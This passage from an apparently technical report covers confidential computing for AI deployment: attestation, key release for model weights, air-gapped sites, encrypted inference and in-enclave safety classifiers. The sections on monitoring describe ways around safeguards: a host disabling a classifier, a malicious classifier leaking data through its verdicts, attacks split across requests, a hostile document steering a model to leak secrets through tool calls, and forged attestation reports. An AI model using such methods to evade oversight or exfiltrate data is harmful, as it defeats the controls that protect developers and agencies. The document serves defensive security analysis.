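6. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with those its policy approves. If both checks pass, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and returns it.
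7. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

On an NVIDIA system, the weights then cross to the GPU through the encrypted bounce buffer, so the developer's policy should also require a valid attestation from the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* says that any component able to read the unencrypted weights, requests or key-value cache must be inside the attested boundary. An operator therefore can't attach an outside monitoring program that reads any of them.

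*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a prototype that divides step 6 among three services. An online Intel service checks the attestation and issues a token. A key broker compares the token with its release policy, and a separate KMS applies its own policy before supplying the data key. An attacker who rewrites one policy may still be blocked by the other. However, the KMS gives the data key to the broker, which then encrypts it for the TEE, so a compromised broker could keep a readable copy whenever an honest machine asks for the key. The prototype also relies heavily on Intel, which makes the processor, checks the attestation and supplies the broker. One of the draft's three authors works for Intel.

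### What the checks establish

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware signature and certificates | A chip from the named maker signed the report | Whether an attacker has stolen the signing key and forged the report |
| Measurement | The TEE started with approved software and settings | Whether that software is safe, and whether someone has since exploited a bug in it |
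| Single-use challenge | The machine produced the report for this request | Whether the machine will still be in the same state an hour later |
| Public key inside the report | Only the TEE that produced the report can open the reply | Whether the loader will leak the data key afterwards |
| Developer's signature on the weights | The file is the one the developer released | Whether this machine should be allowed to decrypt it |

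The public key in the report stops an attacker from benefiting from a report copied from an honest machine. The KMS would accept the copy, but the attacker could not decrypt the reply without the private key inside that machine's TEE. An old report is also of little use unless the matching private key has leaked. To guard against that case, the KMS sends a random single-use number, which the machine includes in its report, and rejects any report without it.

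The policy must check the TEE's settings as well as its program. Some TEEs have a debug mode that lets an operator inspect what is running inside. If the KMS releases the data key to a TEE in that mode, the host can read the key, so the policy must reject any TEE with debug mode turned on.

The loader must also check that it is connected to the real KMS, because the host relays all its traffic. An attacker impersonating the KMS could supply a different data key and a different set of encrypted weights. The loader would then run the attacker's model and still have the correct measurement, which covers the loader but not the weights it loads afterwards. An agency that needs to know which model is running therefore also needs evidence about the weights. Bartock and colleagues' demonstration turns off the check on the key broker's certificate to simplify the setup, so an agency should not copy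 its settings into a working system.

### Where to keep the wrapping key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the KMS.

| Location | Main advantage | Who might still obtain the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud, in the developer's account | Often has built-in support for checking attestations | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the account |
| The developer's own server | The host does not control the policy | An intruder on that server, or someone who exploits a mistake in its checks |
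| Inside the TEE | No usable key exists outside protected hardware | Someone who breaks the TEE or the loader |

The host's cloud is the most convenient place to keep the wrapping key, but it is exposed to a policy-edit attack. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps its encrypted weights in Amazon's cloud storage and the wrapping key in Amazon's KMS. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds both and edits the key's policy so that the account may decrypt. The KMS then unwraps the data key for the attacker, who needs neither a TEE nor a forged attestation. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, so a developer that wants protection from the host should not use the host's KMS.

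If the KMS runs on the developer's own server, the host no longer controls the policy. An intruder on the developer's server could still edit it, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this arrangement eliminates the risk of an attacker doing so. The developer also has to build the service, protect its keys and write the code that validates attestations, and a small mistake in that code could admit a malicious TEE. The ministry's data centre must now reach the KMS over an outside network, and if that connection fails, a restarted server there cannot load the model.

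RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights sets a stricter rule for SL4 and SL5. The TEE must generate the encryption key, and the key must be stored only there. This excludes the other two locations, because both keep a usable key outside the TEE, where an administrator or thief might obtain it or a court might order its disclosure. Code inside the TEE may use the key for inference but may never output it. RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attack, and noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not.

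The rule is hard to put into practice. Weights that arrived before a TEE generated its key cannot have been encrypted with that key, so they must first enter under another key or come from training inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest confidential training as one answer. The other is to train on tightly secured servers and destroy the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready. Restarts are also a problem, because some TEEs have neither permanent storage nor a confidential way to regenerate the same key. One workaround is to keep a TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but a long power cut would then make the stored weights unreadable until the developer supplied them again.

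Wherever the KMS runs, it should log every decryption. A server needs the data key only when it loads the model, so a key request that does not match a planned start or a known failure deserves investigation.

NVIDIA treats key release as a separate role that someone other than the developer can perform. By default, whoever performs it may not administer the host, so a rogue server administrator cannot also approve a malicious loader. This separation does not help if the person who approves loaders is dishonest, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the architecture does not prevent. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one tested system, with AMD processors and Blackwell GPUs, that uses products from the security company Fortanix for attestation and key release.

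### Who needs to read the loader

A loader that leaks data can still pass attestation. It could log the agency's requests outside the TEE or send the developer's weights out through the host's relay.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that all three parties must be able to audit the loader's source code. The developer and host could own the code jointly, but if they shared it only with each other, the agency couldn't audit it, so the agency's best option is open source. Publishing the loader doesn't have to reveal the model, because the design treats the architecture as encrypted data that arrives with the weights. The loader has to be generic anyway, because the host holds an unencrypted copy and could extract any secret written into it. A generic loader can also run several models and may need few changes, so one careful audit remains useful for longer.

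NVIDIA takes a less demanding position, saying the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network routes, logging rules and attestation evidence without full access to each other's proprietary code. It accepts that high-assurance systems may still need source review or an independent audit, particularly for code that handles customers' data. Companies may well prefer this arrangement, since fast serving software can itself be a trade secret. But NVIDIA also says its architecture does not protect against a malicious virtual machine image from the developer, or against an application that logs requests. Nothing else in the design covers those two risks, so an audit is hard to avoid if the ministry is sending classified reports. An independent auditor with clearance could examine the code without publishing it, although the ministry would then have to trust the auditor.

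### From source code to the running program

An auditor reads source code, but the server runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from the source. Whoever builds the binary, or a hacker who breaks into the build computer, could add a few lines that nobody audited. The binary's measurement would match on every machine, but it would identify the altered program.

A reproducible build removes the need to trust one builder, because the same source and tools always produce an identical file. The developer builds the loader and publishes the binary. The agency and host each build it from the audited source, compare their results with the published file, and discard their own copies. If the files match, the agency can calculate the measurement itself and knows which source code it represents.

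The whole build process has to be reproducible. It usually has three stages: compiling the program, putting it in a container with the libraries it needs, and packaging the container as an image that the TEE can start. A timestamp added at any stage would change the final hash even if the program were identical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that Bazel, an open-source build tool, can produce reproducible images for Google's confidential computing service. If a team cannot make its build reproducible, it can use software such as BinDiff to compare the binary with the source, but an analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless.

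The three parties' builds of the loader can match and still be unsafe, either because the source is unsafe or because all three used the same compromised compiler or library. RAND cites a 2024 case in which a maintainer unknowingly accepted a backdoor into a widely used Linux component. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk on SGX, Intel's earlier TEE technology, that showed build tools being downloaded over an unencrypted connection that an attacker could tamper with. They recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the loader needs. This is difficult for a language model because its serving software may include PyTorch and many other packages.

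### Old versions that still pass

Even an audited loader will have bugs. Suppose the developer approves version 1 in March, discovers in June that a malformed request can take control of it, and releases version 2. If the KMS policy still accepts version 1, an attacker who controls the host can start it on genuine hardware. The signature is valid, the measurement is on the approved list and the challenge is fresh, so the KMS returns the data key. The attacker then sends the malformed request and takes the weights from inside the TEE.

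Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). Installing version 2 on every server does not prevent it, because the attacker can keep a copy of version 1. The developer has to remove version 1's measurement from the KMS policy. Bartock and colleagues say a release policy may also require up-to-date TEE firmware, so that a machine running an old, vulnerable version cannot obtain the key even if its loader is current.

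If the developer withdraws version 1 before the host has updated every server, any server still on that version will be unable to load the model after a restart, but waiting leaves the attack possible. A short overlap with a fixed end date is a reasonable compromise for an ordinary update, but a serious flaw may justify taking servers out of service.

Removing a measurement also has no effect on keys the KMS has already released. A server running version 1 keeps the data key and the unencrypted weights in memory until someone stops it. If an attacker has copied the data key, the developer must re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but this doesn't protect copies of the weights the attacker has already made.

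### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each developer and host could agree on their own format for these approvals, but an agency using several models would then have to maintain several systems. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique on its purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

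The manifest is a file that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights and lists the approved loader measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The developer signs it, and so does the custodian, the organisation that runs the key-release service. A key broker then follows much the same steps as the KMS in the reference design, issuing a single-use challenge and sending a reply that only the attested machine can open. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Siddique, Agentic AI Foundation) explains that the broker must know in advance which manifest to accept. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with new keys and present it as genuine.

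The two signatures make the policy-edit attack harder. A cloud administrator who added a measurement to the list would invalidate the developer's signature, and a correctly working broker would reject the file. But the custodian still runs the broker, and if the broker is an ordinary server, the custodian could replace the software that checks signatures or take the key directly. The manifest therefore makes policy changes visible, but where to keep the key remains an open question.

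The standard also covers keys that a broker has already released. The protected machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving and erase the key. This lets the developer withdraw a vulnerable loader that is still running, but only if the loader does stop and erase the key, so the auditors have to examine its code as well. In the article, Siddique acknowledges that a Python program changing its recorded state to "expired" does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

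The public demonstration tests much less than the standard is meant to provide. In Siddique's run, the broker released a key for an approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed. Both requests used synthetic attestation evidence produced by software, and the key was a placeholder. The run loaded no model and used no TEE. Pogorelec reports that the broker and the protected workload ran in one ordinary Python process.

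The reference software passes all 91 checks in the accompanying test suite, but these use made-up certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The results give some assurance that the software applies its rules correctly, but they don't show that a real server would keep the key secret. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which would be better evidence if another group reproduced it. It also reports that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files, so others should be able to confirm that the released package comes from the published source. The specification is still a developer preview, so a ministry could use it to plan a purchase but should not yet make it a purchasing requirement.

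### Behind an air gap

At an air-gapped site, a machine can reach the key service directly only if that service is inside the building. The site also needs its own verifier, the software that checks attestation reports. Bartock and colleagues' prototype would fail there because it sends each attestation to Intel's online service.

Checking a signature is arithmetic, so it needs no network. Staff can bring in the chip makers' certificates and the approved measurements before the servers start. Revocation is harder without a network, because chip makers keep updating their lists of keys and certificates that verifiers should no longer trust. If a courier delivers a new list on the first of each month and a chip maker revokes a stolen key on the second, the site will accept forgeries made with that key for about four weeks. More frequent deliveries shorten this period but cannot eliminate it.

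The site also has to decide what happens when the verifier's updated list arrives late. The verifier can reject every new request once its current list expires, which could stop a defence ministry's model during a crisis, or it can keep using the old one. A sensible policy might let running servers continue for a fixed period while refusing to admit new ones. Either rule requires a clock that the host cannot turn back, or an administrator could make an expired list or certificate appear current. The Weight Custody Manifest's renewals have the same weakness, and Siddique's article says operators must connect them to a suitable time source.

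The hardest question is who controls the KMS at the ministry's own site, where the ministry controls the building and probably everything in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that if anyone other than the developer controls the KMS, and only software enforces the policy, the developer loses its assurance that the weights are released only to an approved machine. The developer could install a tamper-resistant key device and have its own cleared staff manage it, or use a KMS inside the TEE and accept the difficulties with restarts.

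In principle, a courier could carry the protocol's messages instead. The loader would produce its attestation report, the courier would take the file out of the building, and the developer would check it and send back the data key encrypted for that TEE. The messages are small, and nobody could use the reply on another machine. But the private key exists only in the TEE's memory, so a restart before the courier returned would make the reply useless, and every later restart would need another trip. Security officers may also object to carrying any file out of a classified site. This method might suit a few servers that run for months but would be a poor choice for a service that has to recover quickly.

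Updates travel into the site, which is the easier direction. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes packaging encrypted weights as a signed container image, the standard format for distributing cloud software. Red Hat developed the idea with the Tinfoil community for connected systems, but a courier can carry such an image on a disk. RAND's measures for SL3 and above require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy of the full weights, and a disk bound for a government site would count as a new copy.

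A loader update should include the new binary, the source code so that the site can rebuild the binary and check that it matches, the new approved measurement, an instruction to withdraw the old one, and the latest revocation lists. The developer should sign and number each delivery, and the KMS should reject a number lower than the last one it accepted. Otherwise, an insider could present an old delivery with a valid signature and restore approval for a vulnerable loader. Patches also arrive more slowly than at a connected site. RAND's SL3 measures call for production systems to install critical security updates within seven days, which is not possible with monthly courier deliveries.

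However, an air-gapped site can easily adopt what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "controlled availability", which keeps the KMS disconnected until a server needs to decrypt the weights. Staff would connect it when a server starts, watch for the single expected request and disconnect it once the loader has the data key. An attacker who got into the site's network at any other time could not query the KMS. But a server that fails at night stays down until authorised staff arrive, so the site needs either spare servers with the model already loaded or staff on call. The two companies suggest this precaution for particularly risky models with strictly controlled access. It is incompatible with keeping the KMS in a permanently running TEE, so a developer following RAND's rule would have to choose between the two protections.

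## Keeping requests secret while still screening and logging them

A developer can use attestation to decide whether a machine should receive a model's weights. An agency can use it in much the same way to decide whether a machine should receive the analyst's report. The agency's own computer makes this decision, usually at the start of each session. If the system works as intended, nobody outside the TEE can read the request, including the people who would normally notice if someone misused the model.

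### Two places to decrypt a request

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the simpler one, the ministry's computer encrypts the report with TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites. The contractor's front-end server decrypts it and forwards the text to the TEE. The contractor can read everything, so encrypting the text again for the last step would gain nothing. This design may still suit a developer that only wants to protect its weights, and it lets the contractor keep using its existing load balancers, filters and logs. But those tools also put the text at risk. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its service, warns that a load balancer that decrypts traffic may end up logging thousands of requests during troubleshooting.

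In the other design, end-to-end encryption, only the TEE can decrypt the request. The client can encrypt it with the public key in the TEE's attestation report, or with a key held in a KMS whose policy lets only the attested TEE decrypt. If the client uses a KMS key, an attacker who can edit the policy could gain access to requests, just as they could to weights, so the agency should run that KMS itself.

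The public-key version is safe only if the client finishes its checks before it sends any text. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells encrypted access to its models, describes such a client in *Verifying Your Deployment*. The client runs much the same checks on the processor and GPU as a KMS does before releasing a key, and sends nothing if any check fails. Cohere's web app also shows a green shield beside each verified model, but the company warns customers not to rely on it because nothing ties the shield to their actual connection.

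The Stanford prototype by Biderman and colleagues creates new keys for every session, so a thief who later steals a long-term key cannot decrypt old conversations. However, the prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the virtual machine's code is closed, so its users still had to trust Microsoft despite these checks.

### What can leak from an encrypted service

Encrypting the connection does not protect text that the program itself sends elsewhere, and it does not hide how much the program sends or when.

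Shared caches are one source of leaks. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions, so serving software often keeps the key-value cache for that text and reuses it. A request that matches a stored beginning gets its first token sooner. If a ministry shares the cache with another customer, that customer can guess how one of the ministry's documents begins, submit the guess and time the first token. A fast response suggests that someone has already sent that text. The TEE does not prevent this, because the cache is shared inside it. The operator can give each agency its own cache, although this means repeating some computation. Teams with different clearances in the same ministry may also need separate caches.

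Retrieval can expose more information. A model that answers questions about an agency's files first searches a document store, then adds the passages it finds to the prompt. If the store is outside the TEE, its operator can see the searches and which passages matched. The numerical index used for the search also carries information about the documents' contents, so encrypting the documents alone is not enough.

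Tool calls send text out of the TEE by design. If the analyst's model queries a public search engine, the search company receives the query, which may include a name from the classified report. A hostile document could also contain instructions that trick the model into putting secrets in such a call. Attestation would still succeed, because the approved program is allowed to open that connection. The agency therefore needs a short list of permitted destinations, enforced by code inside the TEE.

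When a program crashes, the operating system may save a copy of its memory for engineers to examine, and that copy can contain prompts. Error messages also sometimes include the input that caused the fault. To prevent such leaks, Apple left remote shells and general-purpose logging out of its servers. Only log fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the servers.

Message length and timing are harder to hide. Chat services often send each token as soon as the model produces it. If every token travels in its own encrypted message, an eavesdropper can estimate word lengths from message sizes, and a run of word lengths can reveal the subject. Padding messages to a fixed size and sending them at regular intervals hides this pattern but adds delay and traffic. Cohere's *Security Model* lists timing, sizes and the name of the model among the risks its design does not fully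 remove. A contractor that sees a defence ministry's requests triple at two in the morning may also guess from the volume alone that something is happening.

Stored memory adds a risk because the text remains after the request ends. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory for Google's confidential service, available across a user's devices. Any such memory needs a key that survives a restart, which again raises the problem of where to keep the key.

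### What outsiders can check in three deployed systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request only for a small group of servers whose measurements appear in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. An attacker who has broken into one server therefore can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This protection depends on having a large number of users, which a ministry with its own servers doesn't have.

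Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version within 90 days of logging it, along with tools for running the software on a Mac. It publishes source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers can confirm which program is running but must work out much of its behaviour from the binary.

That access has already exposed a flaw in the program that sets up a server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one of the security company's researchers found it using Apple's tools. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect records about inference to an outside computer. Apple awarded $150,000 for the discovery. Checking measurements could not have revealed the flaw, because the faulty program was part of the software Apple had approved.

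In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which makes it a closer model for an agency using someone else's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation of any component that could leak users' data if compromised depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps a ledger of every machine in the fleet. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

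An agency could buy Cohere's Model Vault. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reported the launch of its encrypted version on 16 September. Each customer gets dedicated machines, currently in the United States, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*. Kerner could not establish whether verification happened once at startup or for every request. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* says the client verifies the machine in every session and that each answer carries a certificate the customer can check and keep.

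On AMD machines, the client checks the processor's evidence itself and uses an NVIDIA online service to check the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. An air-gapped site could not use either arrangement without changes.

Cohere's documentation describes its code as open source and reproducibly built, but Kerner reported at launch that the company still planned to open the full serving software. An agency should have someone rebuild the software before relying on Cohere's claim. Even then, some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud company remains closed.

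Auditors should also examine how approval policies are updated and how decryption keys are shared. On AMD machines, the client downloads new approval policies and installs any with a valid signature. The signature shows where a policy came from, but not that anyone independent has read the software it approves. A cautious agency would hold back each new policy until its own auditor had examined the release. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* says a customer's machines share their decryption keys with one another once they have passed attestation, so that any of them can answer any request. An attacker who broke into one of these machines could read all of that customer's traffic under the shared key, whereas one who broke into an Apple server could decrypt only a small portion of requests.

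Outsiders can read detailed audit reports on Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The security firm Trail of Bits found that a malicious server could give one client a unique encryption key and so identify its user. It also found that attestation reports had no single-use number, so an attacker who extracted a key through physical access could have kept using an old report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this flaw. The auditors rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, and by late 2025 Meta had only partly solved it.

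### Why developers and auditors want the records

Under the NIST draft on AI data centres, operators should log prompts and answers, but end-to-end encryption hides both from them. Developers also want these records, to detect misuse and to catch customers who collect answers to train a copy of the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, cite a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations.

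Anthropic changed its retention rules in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, the company keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days, and may keep flagged ones for up to two years. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reports that three customers, two of them major government contractors, cut back their use or demanded new guarantees in response. Booz Allen barred the models from its proprietary cybersecurity work.

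Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and choose fully automated review. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, says the system looks for misuse spread across many requests. That is hard to do in a service that deletes each request after answering it, because an attacker can divide an intrusion into fifty harmless-looking questions, and each question used to copy a model may be ordinary.

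An agency and a developer could settle the conflict in several ways, which they can also combine.

| Arrangement | What the developer can read | What the host can read | What the agency can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier inside the TEE | Verdicts | Ciphertext, sizes and times | Its own requests, and verdicts if the design shares them |
| Logs encrypted to the agency's inspector | Nothing, unless the inspector shares it | Ciphertext, sizes and times | The inspector can read everything; other staff see only their own requests |
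| Counts without content | Totals | Totals | Totals, and its own requests |
| Attestation of the classifier | Proof of which classifier is running | The same proof | The same proof, and its own requests |

### A classifier that releases only a verdict

A safety classifier is a separate model or filter that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. Running inside the TEE, it can read the analyst's text without exposing the text to the contractor. Meta's Private Processing already has such a component, which checks message summaries against the company's standards.

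Zhang and colleagues give an idea of what a verdict might contain and how often it would be wrong. Their method prompts Claude to assess each conversation straight after answering. They do not describe it as running in a TEE. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Since the conversation is already in the key-value cache, the assessment needs little extra computation. The method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

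Suppose a ministry has 10,000 conversations a day and the stronger classifier would flag 50 of them. At those rates, the method would catch 39 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. If each alarm sent the conversation to the developer's reviewers, they would read about a hundred innocent conversations every day. The false-alarm rate could be much higher for a team whose legitimate work resembles an attack. A user who has manipulated the model into helping may also have manipulated its assessment.

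The verdict can itself leak text. A written explanation might quote the classified report, so a confidential system should omit explanations and allow only fixed categories. Even fixed categories can leak some information. With eight types of harm and four priority levels, a verdict has 32 possible values, or five bits. A malicious classifier could use these values as a code. At 10,000 conversations a day, it could leak 50,000 bits, enough for two or three pages of plain text. The agency can reduce this leak by releasing only daily totals, or by delaying the verdicts and limiting their number.

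To find misuse spread over many requests, the classifier needs access to earlier ones. The TEE could keep a running record for each user, but it would then hold sensitive data for longer, and it would lose the record at every restart unless it stored an encrypted copy. If an agency wants nothing retained, its classifier will miss attacks split across several requests over time.

### Logs that only an inspector can open

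The program in the TEE can write a full record of each request and answer, encrypt it with an agency inspector's public key, and give the ciphertext to the contractor for storage. The inspector keeps the private key away from the servers, ideally on a device that needs two officials to unlock it. This could satisfy a logging requirement while keeping the text from the contractor, the developer and the ministry's system administrators.

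The archive is attractive to thieves because anyone who steals the inspector's key can read years of requests. If the inspector loses the key, nobody can read the logs. The contractor can't read the records but can delete them, so the program should number each record and include a hash of the previous one so that gaps can be detected. An inspector who opens the archive only after a complaint will discover misuse long after it happened.

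The developer has to rely on the inspector to look for the right things. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, for example, the customer that owns the data decides what to log and keep, and the developer has no access to the platform's logs. But someone looking for improper use of official files may not recognise an attempt to copy a model.

Anthropic's new safeguards look similar because the customer can hold both the storage and the keys, each of which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes as optional. According to The Stack, however, the customer must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The arrangement limits where the records go and whether Anthropic's staff see them, but it doesn't hide them from Anthropic's software. Customers must apply for it, and Anthropic may withdraw it, according to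 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. An agency that relies on such an option for compliance should get a contract that prevents its withdrawal.

### Counts without content

Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that the company and its infrastructure can see the model's name, latency, throughput, machine load, and the timing and volume of traffic. This information is enough to bill customers, plan capacity and enforce usage limits.

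Total usage counts are weak evidence of misuse. Someone who wanted a million answers to train a copy of the model could collect 2,740 a day for a year. In a ministry with 10,000 conversations a day, that would raise total use by 27%, an increase that a popular new tool could easily explain. Counting by user account would make the collector stand out, but it would also show the developer how individual officials work. Neither count would reveal a single request for help with a weapon.

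The agency can round the counts and release them weekly so that they reveal less. This hides a sudden burst of activity from the developer, but the contractor that carries the traffic can still see the burst as it happens.

### Proving to the developer that the classifier is running

If the model runs on the ministry's own site, the developer may worry that someone will turn the classifier off. Because the developer controls the weights, it can prevent this by building the classifier into the loader and setting the KMS policy to release the data key only to that version of the loader. A machine without the classifier then can't decrypt the model. The parts for this exist, but neither Apple nor Cohere needs to prove to an outside developer that a classifier is running, because each controls its own serving software.

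Because the loader's measurement does not cover files loaded later, a host could supply an empty classifier or set the threshold so high that the classifier never raises an alarm. The attestation report therefore needs to include hashes of the classifier's weights and settings. An auditor also has to confirm that no request can reach the model without passing through the classifier. Even then, the developer knows only that the classifier is running, and has to test separately how well it works on the ministry's requests.

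The developer may want to keep the classifier's code secret, so that attackers cannot practise against a copy, and to update it as they adapt. The agency wants to read the code because the classifier sees every secret request. A possible compromise is for the developer to supply the classifier as encrypted weights, with an open, audited program between it and the outside world. That program would release only a verdict in the fixed format, at a limited rate. The developer could then replace the classifier without a new audit each time, and the agency would know the maximum amount of information the classifier could leak. But the agency would not know what the classifier was looking for, so the developer could quietly extend its criteria from weapons to, for example, the ministry's choice of suppliers.

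Delivery of verdicts to the developer is another weak point, because the host relays every message and can discard unfavourable ones. If the program numbers its verdicts, the developer can spot a missing one. A stricter design would stop the model unless the developer's signed acknowledgement arrived within a set time. That would let a private company switch off a defence ministry's model, which many ministries would refuse. Behind an air gap, the verdicts and acknowledgements would have to travel by courier, so the time limit would need to be weeks.

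Combining these arrangements gives each party some of what it wants. The classifier might flag record 4,812 as a high-priority case of suspected hacking, and the developer could ask the inspector to open that record. This works well against a rogue employee or an intruder with a stolen password, but badly if the agency's leadership ordered the misuse, because the inspector answers to the same leadership. The developer could then refuse to renew access to the weights, but it would have to decide based only on the classifier's verdict and a record number, without seeing the conversation.

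## How the protections have been broken, and what a guarded building adds

Releasing weights, accepting a classified report and proving that a classifier is running all depend on hardware that keeps its memory private and its signing keys secret. Since 2025 researchers have defeated both protections on Intel and AMD processors. Some of the attacks require a person to open the server, but others need only control of the host's software, so an administrator could carry them out remotely.

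### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In autumn 2025 university researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot. It lets an attacker watch or interfere with the encrypted traffic between the module and the processor. Intel (2025) describes the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, as attacks on SGX, its older TEE technology. In the third, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to current servers.

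| Attack | What the interposer does | Hardware affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Watches encrypted memory | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 memory | Secrets in SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | SGX on the same processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Watches encrypted memory | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines |

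All three exploit how these processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an eavesdropper who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer without decrypting anything. Cryptographic software often handles a secret key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values, so this repetition can reveal that secret key.

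Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large model would not have fitted under the old limit. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so a full repair needs new hardware.

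Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. At that price, the Confidential Computing Consortium's promise that reading data from a TEE would not be economically viable is hard to defend. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which would stop an ordinary burglar but not whoever hosts the machine.

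Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that authenticates an Intel processor's attestation reports. The machine had every security update, and Intel's status check rated it fully trusted. With the key, they could sign a report for any software, whether or not it ran in a TEE. They then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. This let a GPU job running outside any TEE pass NVIDIA's attestation, although they had not compromised the GPU itself.

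AMD's processors resisted the attack somewhat better. The researchers recovered a customer's signing keys from cryptographic software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. But the attack did not let them forge attestation reports, because AMD's security processor keeps the attestation key out of main memory.

The forged Intel reports are the bigger problem for the ministry and the developer, because the attacker doesn't have to go near the ministry's server. An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and send the developer's KMS a forged report with an approved measurement. If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, it returns the data key. If the analyst's computer does the same check, it could encrypt the classified report for the attacker's machine.

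### Attacks that need only software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that an attacker can forge AMD's attestation reports too, at least on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root secret behind those reports without opening the server.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a bug in old firmware would not expose the keys for newer versions. The security processor derives each firmware version's key by repeatedly hashing a root secret, with fewer rounds for newer versions. In simplified form, the seed for version v is the root secret hashed 255 − v times, so version 11 takes 244 rounds and version 10 takes 245. Someone who steals the seed for version 10 can hash it again to get the seed for version 9, but cannot reverse the hash to get the one for version 11. But an attacker who has the root secret can compute the seed for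 every version.

Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with almost no technical detail. They then recovered the stored root secret, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against changes. An attacker who recovers this secret can make an old, vulnerable machine appear fully updated. A key policy that requires current firmware, as Bartock and colleagues suggest, would not prevent this.

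The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which staff can do remotely through the baseboard management controller. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier one that uses a disclosed flaw. That reply does little to help customers who still rent Milan servers, because the disclosed flaw is in startup code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. The safest response is for developers and agencies to refuse reports from Milan processors.

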